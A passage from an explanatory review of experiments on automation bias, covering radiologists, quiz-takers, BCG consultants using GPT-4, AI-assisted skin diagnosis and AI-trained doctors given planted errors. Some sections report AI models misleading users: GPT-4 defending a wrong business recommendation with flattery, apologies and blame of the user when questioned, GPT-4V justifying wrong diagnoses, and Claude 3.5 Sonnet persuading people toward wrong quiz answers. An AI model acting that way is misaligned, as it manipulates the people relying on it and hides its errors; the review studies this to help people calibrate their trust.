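| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 0.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow ratings that overstated how suspicious an image was.

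The d′ values in the last column are calculated from these percentages. They suggest that experience helped radiologists tell the AI's wrong ratings from its correct ones, rather than only making them more suspicious of it. When the AI's rating was correct, a radiologist who got the image wrong had rejected good advice. The very experienced did so on 17.7% of such images and the inexperienced on 20.3%, so the very experienced were no more likely to reject the AI when it was right. When the AI's rating was wrong, a radiologist who got the image right had rejected bad advice. The very experienced did so on 45.5% of such images and the inexperienced on 19.8%. The inexperienced therefore rejected good and bad advice at almost the same rate. These values of d′ are probably too low, because they leave out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong rating but chose another wrong one.

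Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a real tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice for reasons like these. It still considers the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, and concludes that experience weakened the effect but did not remove it.

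The two mammography studies may be compatible, even though the best readers suffered most in one and the most experienced suffered least in the other. Trusting the program can make a strong reader miss a difficult cancer that a weak reader would have missed anyway. The study of 50 readers measured that loss by comparing each person's work with and without the program. Dratsch and colleagues instead compared how people did with good and bad advice, which shows who was better at resisting the bad advice.

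A newer experiment tracked radiologists' eyes to see how wrong AI advice affects their search. When the AI wrongly gave a mammogram the all-clear, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their skill at recognizing suspicious shadows.

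### Quiz-takers who stopped saying "I don't know"

Pilots and radiologists used specialised aids in work they had trained for. Chatbots will answer questions on almost anything, including subjects on which the user has no view and the best response is often to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects such admissions.

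The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely mention online, so a language model would tend to invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice rather than how often AI gives it.

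In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the AI's answer declined only 3%. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, even though attempting more questions might have produced more correct answers by luck. The AI's answers therefore replaced some that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

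In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. People with AI answered only 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 75.9. The ratings were not probability estimates, so they can be compared with accuracy only loosely, but such a wide gap still indicates very poor calibration.

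The researchers then tried paying for accuracy. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first experiment with payment, people with AI declined hardly more often than before. In the next one, every question came with a reminder of the payment, and people with AI declined 8% of questions, up from 2%. People with the same incentives but no AI declined 41%. Those who could ask the AI for answers did so less often when money was at stake, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. The last experiment displayed the AI's answers automatically, and payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. In each of the last two experiments, payment recovered about a third of the accuracy that people had lost by having the AI.

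These results do not show that payment made people better at recognising wrong answers, because nearly all the advice was wrong and any increase in distrust would have helped. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily with an AI that was usually right, and they did not compare people by experience. Some participants presumably remembered the films, but none would have had years of feedback on details like the colour of a cartoon turtle. An expert who knew the answer well might have kept to it.

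### Why people who could know better still follow

Saved effort is the simplest explanation for automation bias. Suppose a check costs *c*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and the machine is wrong with probability *p*. If the check would reveal any error, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

When a machine improves from one error in 20 outputs to one in 200, each check is worth a tenth as much, and skipping it may be sensible. Paying people for accuracy raises *L*, which may be why it helped the quiz-takers. But users mostly know only the average *p*, and an unusual mammogram may deserve a careful check even if the program is right about nearly all the others.

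People also make these errors after checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes participants in experiments who followed wrong advice even though they had opened enough information to show the mistake. Researchers call this looking but not seeing. Requiring users to open the source may therefore help less than it seems to if they read it expecting it to agree with the AI.

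Learned trust adds to the problem. People who have seen a machine get many cases right reasonably expect it to get the next one right, as the radiologists probably did after ten correct ratings. The prescribing study notes that more accurate aids produce more automation bias, making clinicians even less able to notice the remaining failures. Trust does not have to be exaggerated to have this effect. Skitka's students thought their aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The students who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong made fewer errors. Polished writing from language models might add to such trust. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

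People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of their responsibility. Skitka's students made more errors if they believed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map. Pilots who felt accountable for their own performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable, their performance did not change significantly. The link with felt accountability came from an after-the-fact analysis, and it may only reflect that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Still, Thomas Dratsch recommends making radiologists feel responsible for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

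All of these causes can affect people who know the subject. An experienced radiologist may be able to tell that a rating is wrong, but still not look closely enough to notice, or not feel responsible for doing so. Experience may also not help people notice the machine's influence on them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, recounts an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted it, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. Requarth grants that experts can recognise a plainly wrong suggestion, but argues that noticing a change in one's own view of a problem is a separate skill.

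Experience seems to have served airport security staff better. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compared certified screeners with novices who searched X-ray images with and without a computer aid. The novices detected more with the aid but never matched the experts, whose detection rate was high either way. The experts also agreed with the aid more often than the novices did, though not necessarily out of bias, since people who are usually right will often agree with an aid that is usually right. Their unchanged detection rate could still hide gains on some images and losses on others, as the average did for the 50 mammogram readers. But screeners must take training and tests in recognising such images every six months, so they regularly find out what they have missed, an advantage few professionals have when they use a chatbot.

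## Consultants given GPT-4 and a lesson in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had 758 of its consultants work on realistic business problems in mid-2023. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short lesson in how to use it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time. Comparing the two GPT-4 groups shows whether a lesson in AI skills helps professionals notice when a chatbot is wrong.

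The participants were able people early in their careers. BCG hires about 1% of applicants, and roughly half the participants had worked there for a year or less. They also had reason to try hard, because taking part in good faith counted towards their annual bonus and the firm told managers which participants had come in the top 20%.

### Two tasks that looked equally hard

About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market. They completed up to 18 tasks, including listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 did these tasks well from simple prompts.

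The other 373 consultants advised Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a memo. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, so anyone who relied on the figures alone would choose the wrong brand. The researchers tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4's first answer was also wrong, even when the prompt included the interviews.

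In *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, BCG's own report on the experiment, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) report that users could still get the right answer from GPT-4 by guiding it through the evidence. Good prompting therefore had a fair chance to help on this case.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Someone who can produce a good market analysis can usually do basic arithmetic, but some language models could do only the analysis. A user therefore can't assume that a model that does one task well will manage the next. The frontier also moves with each new model, so delegating well depends on knowing where it currently lies. In this study, a consultant needed to know that GPT-4 was good at coming up with shoe ideas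 and bad at using interview notes to correct a spreadsheet.

### Better shoes and worse advice

| Group | Shoe task: quality (1–10) | Kleding: correct brand | Kleding: time taken | Kleding: coherence of memo (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and lesson | 5.86 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised the quality of answers by 30% without the lesson and 34% with it. The lesson's extra benefit was small but statistically reliable. Consultants with GPT-4 also worked about 25% faster and answered about 12% more questions. Those who had done worst on a warm-up task without AI gained the most.

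On the Kleding case, the consultants with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it, by an average of 19 percentage points. BCG's report gives the drop as 23%, which is the same result expressed as a share of the success rate without AI.

About 84.5% of the consultants without AI solved the case. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about the same share of those with GPT-4 would presumably have solved it unaided. So among consultants who would have been right on their own, at least 16% of those given GPT-4 without the lesson were wrong, as were at least 29% of those given both. Like the pilots and radiologists, these consultants followed wrong advice on the kind of work they did every day.

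Even the consultants who had done best on the warm-up did 17% worse with GPT-4, according to Candelon and colleagues. Consultants who had been at BCG for more than a year chose the right brand about 12 percentage points more often than newer ones. But that figure combines all three groups, so it may mean only that more experienced consultants solve more cases, with or without AI.

Prior familiarity with AI seems to have mattered little. Before the experiment, the consultants answered seven questions about AI, including how often they used ChatGPT and how well they knew prompting techniques. Adding their answers to the statistical model raised the share of variation in correctness that it explained from 9.9% to 10.9%, a smaller increase than seven irrelevant questions would typically produce by chance. But this calculation also includes the consultants who had no AI, so it could miss a benefit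 among those who did.

### Did the lesson do harm?

The lesson took about half an hour. It explained good practice with GPT-4, demonstrated it on a sample task, and let the consultants try GPT-4 on the warm-up problem they had just solved without it. Those about to do the Kleding case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such problems. They then chose the right brand 10.6 percentage points less often than the consultants who had GPT-4 but no lesson.

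Chance could explain that gap. If the lesson had no effect, a difference this large would turn up in roughly one experiment in 11, so it falls short of the usual standard of one in 20. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from 22 points worse to 1 point better. The evidence that the lesson did harm is therefore weak, although Candelon and colleagues say the trained consultants did "considerably worse". There is much stronger evidence that the lesson brought no large benefit.

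If the harm was real, the most likely cause is that the lesson made people rely on GPT-4 more. The trained consultants finished the Kleding case about five minutes sooner than the untrained ones, a statistically reliable difference. On the shoe task, they also kept more of GPT-4's wording in their answers. That was a good strategy there, because people who edited the model's draft tended to make it worse. Greater reliance would help on the shoe task and hurt on the Kleding case, which matches the results.

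In signal detection terms, such a lesson would have raised the consultants' criterion for rejecting GPT-4's output without making them more sensitive to its errors. Greater sensitivity should have led them to keep the good shoe ideas and reject the bad advice on Kleding. This interpretation is tentative, because different people did the two tasks and only the Kleding group heard the warning about reasoning. Copying can also result from skill, when someone improves the model's answer over several prompts and then uses it. But any such skill did not lead to more correct answers on the Kleding case.

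Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Practising on the warm-up problem may also have increased their trust in the model. If GPT-4 handled that problem well, the consultants had just seen it succeed on a case much like the next one, which could have outweighed a general warning. BCG's lesson was mainly about getting good results from the tool, whereas Linda Skitka's lesson for students, which did reduce one kind of error, was about the errors themselves.

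### Persuasive memos and a stubborn model

BCG consultants and business students also graded the Kleding memos for coherence and persuasiveness, without knowing which brand was right. GPT-4 raised these scores whether or not the recommendation was correct. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10 after adjustment for differences between the consultants, while correct memos written without AI averaged just under 6. The comparison is rough, partly because the adjustment depends on the 20 or so consultants who were wrong without AI. Still, a manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one.

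Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. But the model had produced its recommendation first and the reasons afterwards, so convincing reasons were poor evidence that the recommendation was right.

Some consultants did question the model, as courses in AI fluency advise. Kate Kellogg of MIT Sloan and colleagues studied 72 who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the Kleding case, and analysed 4,339 prompts. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the model's replies usually defended its original recommendation, and did so more strongly the more people pushed. The first replies added supporting figures. Under further pressure, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion did not change. Sometimes they blamed the user, for instance by suggesting that the user had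 not provided any financial data.

Asking a model to justify its answer is therefore a poor check if it replies with more arguments for the same mistake. Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the conversation and using a separate AI system to criticise the answer. In the Kleding case, consultants could check the answer against the interview notes, which they all had. One consultant worked out a recommendation before turning to GPT-4, then used it only to draft the memo.

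Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used an old model and that the case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was only defending a reasonable opinion, as a business student might against a professor. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI independently chose the same brand, which is hard to explain unless the evidence favoured it, though similar training might account for some of the agreement. More importantly, Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds because of the model's arguments. Some may have accepted its answer before questioning it.

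### What the junior consultants advised

Firms often rely on junior staff to teach senior colleagues about new technology, since juniors tend to try it first. To see whether this would work for generative AI, Kellogg and colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, after the consultants had used GPT-4 on the business case. The consultants had one or two years' work experience and, according to MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024), little earlier experience with generative AI, so they were early users more than fluent ones. The interviewers asked them whether using AI might cause difficulties with their managers, and how they would deal with those difficulties.

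The juniors expected managers to worry about whether the output was accurate, relevant and explainable. They suggested that managers review both the prompts and the answers, and that each team agree on when to use AI. They also proposed training people to validate results, and having AI improve human drafts instead of writing from scratch.

Kellogg and colleagues thought this was poor advice because the juniors did not understand the technology's abilities well, wanted to change people's habits instead of the system, and thought about single projects instead of the whole firm and its suppliers. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, experts would first decide which uses could tolerate errors and would prefer models that link to their sources. The researchers also recommended displaying uncertainty in interfaces, creating a way to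 report incidents, and pressing developers to disclose their systems' limitations. Warwick Business School's *No short cuts to success* adds that the juniors overlooked important risks of introducing AI across a company.

This verdict depends on comparing the juniors' suggestions with what experts in generative AI recommended "at the time", in a passage of the paper quoted by VentureBeat's *Harvard MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff*. The suggestions were not necessarily wrong. The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* reports that the juniors' answers showed a basic understanding of the pitfalls, but relied too much on human judgement. The researchers also asked about working with managers, which would tend to draw answers about managers and projects. Because they interviewed only juniors, they could not show that senior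 staff would have given better advice.

The Kleding results give a more direct reason to doubt the juniors' plan. Validation and review work only if somebody notices the error, and many consultants who could have solved the case missed it. A manager who reviewed only the prompts and the memo would have seen a well-argued recommendation and perhaps a long exchange in which GPT-4 produced arguments for it. The experts' advice also has a weakness, because a firm can't decide which uses it can accept errors in without some idea of how often the model makes them.

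### One case and a 2023 model

The researchers chose the Kleding case, a single problem, because GPT-4 got it wrong. It shows how people behave when a model fails but not how often models fail. The lesson was short, so its results may not apply to longer training, such as the AI-literacy course that doctors took in a later trial. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that more experienced managers might behave differently. BCG had also encouraged its consultants to use GPT-4, and nearly all of them did. People who are free to choose might not use it for problems they trust themselves to solve.

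Current models would very probably choose the right brand, so the case is out of date as a test of AI. But newer models can also produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers. In a later experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans with a financial incentive at persuading people taking a quiz to choose particular answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

BCG's next large experiment tested consultants on tasks beyond their own abilities rather than the model's. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, compared general consultants with data scientists on data science tasks that AI could not fully automate. BCG's *Pushing GenAI’s Limits to Expand Capabilities* reports that on one task, writing code to clean up data, consultants with AI scored 86% of the data scientists' benchmark, 49 percentage points more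 than consultants without AI. Novices can evidently produce good work in an unfamiliar field when the model can do most of it, although a later experiment with office professionals found a "GenAI wall" beyond which AI stopped helping them. However, the coding score measures only the finished work, so a consultant could earn a high score by accepting correct code without being able to recognise incorrect code.

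## Lay people, medical students and family doctors judging skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advice on skin disease to 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians (family doctors). Their study came closer than the BCG experiment, which compared consultants only with other consultants, to showing how people with no knowledge of a field respond to the advice that professionals get. Nature Medicine published a version in August 2026.

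The lay people judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. A tutorial had taught them warning signs, including asymmetry and an irregular border. The medical students and the doctors, who had practised for six years on average, had to name the disease in each photograph and could enter three diagnoses in order. Most of their photographs showed Lyme disease or one of three other conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin.

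Each participant judged 12 photographs with advice from an image classifier, a program trained to recognise skin diseases. The classifier was correct on ten of the 12 for each lay person, and about 79% of the time for the doctors and students. Some participants saw only its prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer and asked it to justify that answer from the photograph, so it also gave reasons for the wrong diagnoses.

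### Written reasons and lay judgement

Lay people working alone judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly, and the advice raised this to 75.8%. Nearly all the gain came from harmless moles, while their detection of melanomas hardly changed. The effect of the advice depended on whether it was right and what came with it.

| Advice shown to lay people | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
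|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Advice with written reasons helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, however, the extra gain and the extra loss could each be due to chance. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 points with a bare prediction. That difference is statistically reliable, since one that large would arise by chance about one time in 30.

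Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy more than right advice raised it, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, pointed out to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Some of this is arithmetic, because people who are right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points but lose up to 70. If lay people's unaided accuracy was the same on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, then when the AI gave written reasons, they switched to its answer in about 44% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and in about 30% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. When it gave only a prediction, the figures were 28% and 21%. Lay people seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the written reasons made them more likely to accept both.

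That can still be a good bargain. Written reasons added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the cost of wrong advice, so they raise overall accuracy if the AI is right with a probability *p* for which

4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*),

which means more than about 58% of the time. The classifier was right 83% of the time. But this counts all errors equally, and mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than the reverse.

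Lay people were also poor judges of the AI's explanations, which three dermatologists rated for quality. When the AI was right, even low-quality written explanations raised lay accuracy by about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to whether their own answers were right.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph of an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves differed in shape. Lay people had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so checking this explanation against the list of warning signs would have made the wrong answer look better. They did not know how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be, which doctors learn by seeing many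 moles.

### Doctors with little to lose

The doctors seemed to resist wrong advice, since their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks experts and novices use explanations differently. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, he says that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence". Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind already, so a bad explanation conflicts with it, whereas novices may use the same explanation to form their opinion.

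This account is plausible, but the doctors' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about as accurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their score on those photographs could have fallen by at most about 11.5 points, even if they had followed all the wrong advice. Lay people's score fell by 21.1 points, but they had far more correct answers to begin with.

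An unchanged score also doesn't mean that the doctors rejected the advice, because a doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times. The doctors could also enter three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion and keep their own. They probably did this often, because the advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points but raised the chance that one of their three choices was right by 43.5 points. Lay people had only two options, so accepting the AI's answer meant rejecting the other.

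Columbia DBMI and Zewe both describe the published article without mentioning the low starting point, and both repeat the claim that doctors resisted the AI's mistakes. In other experiments, wrong advice did worsen clinicians' performance. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised trial in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

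Zewe also reports that the doctors did best with a prediction alone. It raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written reasons, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Written reasons did seem to improve the doctors' calibration. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08 without AI, but 0.49 with written reasons.

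### What the students add

The students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the AI more than doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. That suggests experience makes people defer to AI less, but not that it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The researchers also counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was correct. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the share was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease were also 7.3 percentage points less likely to be deferential.

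The trouble with this measure is that it counts inability as deference. Consider a doctor who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time. Each doctor saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, about 2.5 on average. The chance of getting all of them wrong unaided is roughly

(1 − 0.115)^2.5 ≈ 0.74.

So about three quarters of such doctors would count as deferential without ever following the AI. If the students were right 8% of the time without help, instead of 11.5%, that alone would produce a gap of about the reported size. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before seeing any advice, because people who know less are more likely to fail on the few photographs that decide whether they count as deferential.

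In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years' clinical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but people with five to 10 years, or more than 20, did not differ reliably from the one-to-three-year group. These results do not show the steady pattern implied by Columbia DBMI's stronger claim that resistance to wrong advice rises directly with experience.

Doctors and students who did better on three short puzzles were also less often deferential. In one puzzle, a patch of mould that doubles every day covers a loaf in 40 days, and the question is when it covered half. The tempting answer is 20 days, but the right one is 39. A habit of checking tempting answers may therefore help, in addition to medical knowledge. The study did not measure AI fluency. The questions in its questionnaire on "human-AI collaboration experience" were about trust, such as whether AI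 systems are reliable. Lay people who scored higher on this questionnaire were more often deferential and also slightly more accurate, as one would expect when the AI is usually right.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of the low starting point. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least and most experienced groups each correctly rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working without AI. With the false mark, the figure fell to 23.3% for the least experienced readers and did not change for the most experienced. Readers with moderate experience fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. The inexperienced readers could evidently judge many of these scans correctly but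 abandoned that judgement when they saw the AI's mark. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually hard to sway could have made much of the difference. Still, the result agrees with the mammography experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings best.

### Before or after one's own judgement

If doctors resist bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind, they should resist less when they see the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group judged each photograph before and after seeing the AI's advice. The other saw the advice straight away, gave an answer, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

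Among doctors who got written reasons with the AI's prediction, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the prediction before making their own diagnosis. After adjustment for other differences between the doctors, the gap was 12 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 29), so it could be chance. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. When doctors got only a prediction, the order made no difference to their deference. Among lay people, deference was about eight points higher when the AI's prediction came first, which could also be chance. The order had no detectable effect on the accuracy of anyone's final answers.

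Committing to an answer first doesn't stop the AI from influencing the final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this influence in pathology, where participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. The standard measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

How far people moved toward the AI's estimate was scored from 0, for someone who ignored it, to 1, for someone who adopted it. The average was 0.51, so a person who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle on about 30%. People seemed to move further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both. It is a mistake when the AI's estimate is much worse than the person's own,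 and people may not be able to tell when it is.

A first judgement is also more useful to someone who knows the field. An experienced doctor who disagrees with the AI has a reason to look again, but a novice whose guess differs from the AI's answer has no particular reason to think the AI is wrong.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade lay people because they are easy to follow. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, but a paragraph connects what is visible to a conclusion. It can also change what people see, since someone who has just read "irregular border" may see an ambiguous border as irregular. The experiment did not test these mechanisms, though other studies have found similar effects on people's decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct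 advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. These figures imply a d′ of about 0.3 with or without explanations, so the explanations made people more trusting but hardly better at telling right advice from wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports similar results. People who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and decisions were no more accurate overall.

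But explanations can help a lot. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. By the same rough calculation, d′ was about −0.3 without explanations and 1.2 with them. Explanations written by experts helped less.

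The likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can follow each step of an argument and notice where it fails. Judging whether a mole is asymmetrical enough to be dangerous, by contrast, requires knowledge of other moles. Explanations therefore seem most useful when readers can check them, either against the evidence in front of them or against their own knowledge of the field. According to research summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), giving people sources they can verify also reduces their reliance on wrong answers.

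Dermatologists can use AI explanations that family doctors and lay people may not be able to judge. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also explained them as a dermatologist would, though 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI, which would be a disadvantage when the AI was wrong.

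### Does eloquence hide errors from experts?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluent writing. People who read GPT-4V's reasons got both more information and more fluent prose than those who saw only a prediction, and either could have swayed them. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Experts receive AI advice containing a deliberate logical error. The analysis is the same for everyone, but some experts get a more eloquent version. If those experts miss the error more often, the wording must be responsible.

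The researchers expect eloquence to make experts check less, because advice written the way a professional would write it can seem well reasoned when it isn't. Their abstract reports no results, only "expected contributions". The paper appeared in the Emergent Research Forum of a 2026 information systems conference. The call for papers, AIS's *AMCIS 2026* (2026), lists that forum separately from full papers. Even a positive result would not show whether eloquence had made the experts worse at telling wrong advice from right or only less suspicious of advice in general, unless some of them also saw versions without the error.

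## Doctors trained in AI literacy and given wrong advice

BCG's half-hour lesson for its consultants was too short to make them fluent with AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, led a team that tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The team ran the trial between June and August 2025 and later published it in a journal as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

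### Six cases, three with planted errors

Each of the 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written notes. They could open recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, but didn't have to. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. A comparable error, from an older study of medical interns, is suggesting appendicitis when the patient has a twisted ovary.

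Three doctors who did not know which advice each participant had been offered then scored the answers.

| Score | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows overlap a good deal because the top diagnosis counts heavily in the reasoning score. That score covers three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, while most other items earn one. A plan the team registered in April 2025, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only two points. With the heavier weighting, adopting a wrong diagnosis lowers a doctor's reasoning score more. The change does not affect the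 second row, where the best diagnosis earns full marks and a reasonable alternative earns half.

Both differences are averages over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases would be twice the average, or 28 points (2 × 14.0) for reasoning and about 37 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If the flawed advice affected only the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, they lost about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7) for reasoning on each flawed case. These estimates would be too high if the errors also made doctors distrust the sound recommendations.

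Scores varied more in the group given flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. The mix of cases with sound and flawed advice would explain only part of this difference. Some doctors probably caught the errors or never opened the advice, while others followed it to a badly wrong answer.

### Lost help and harm

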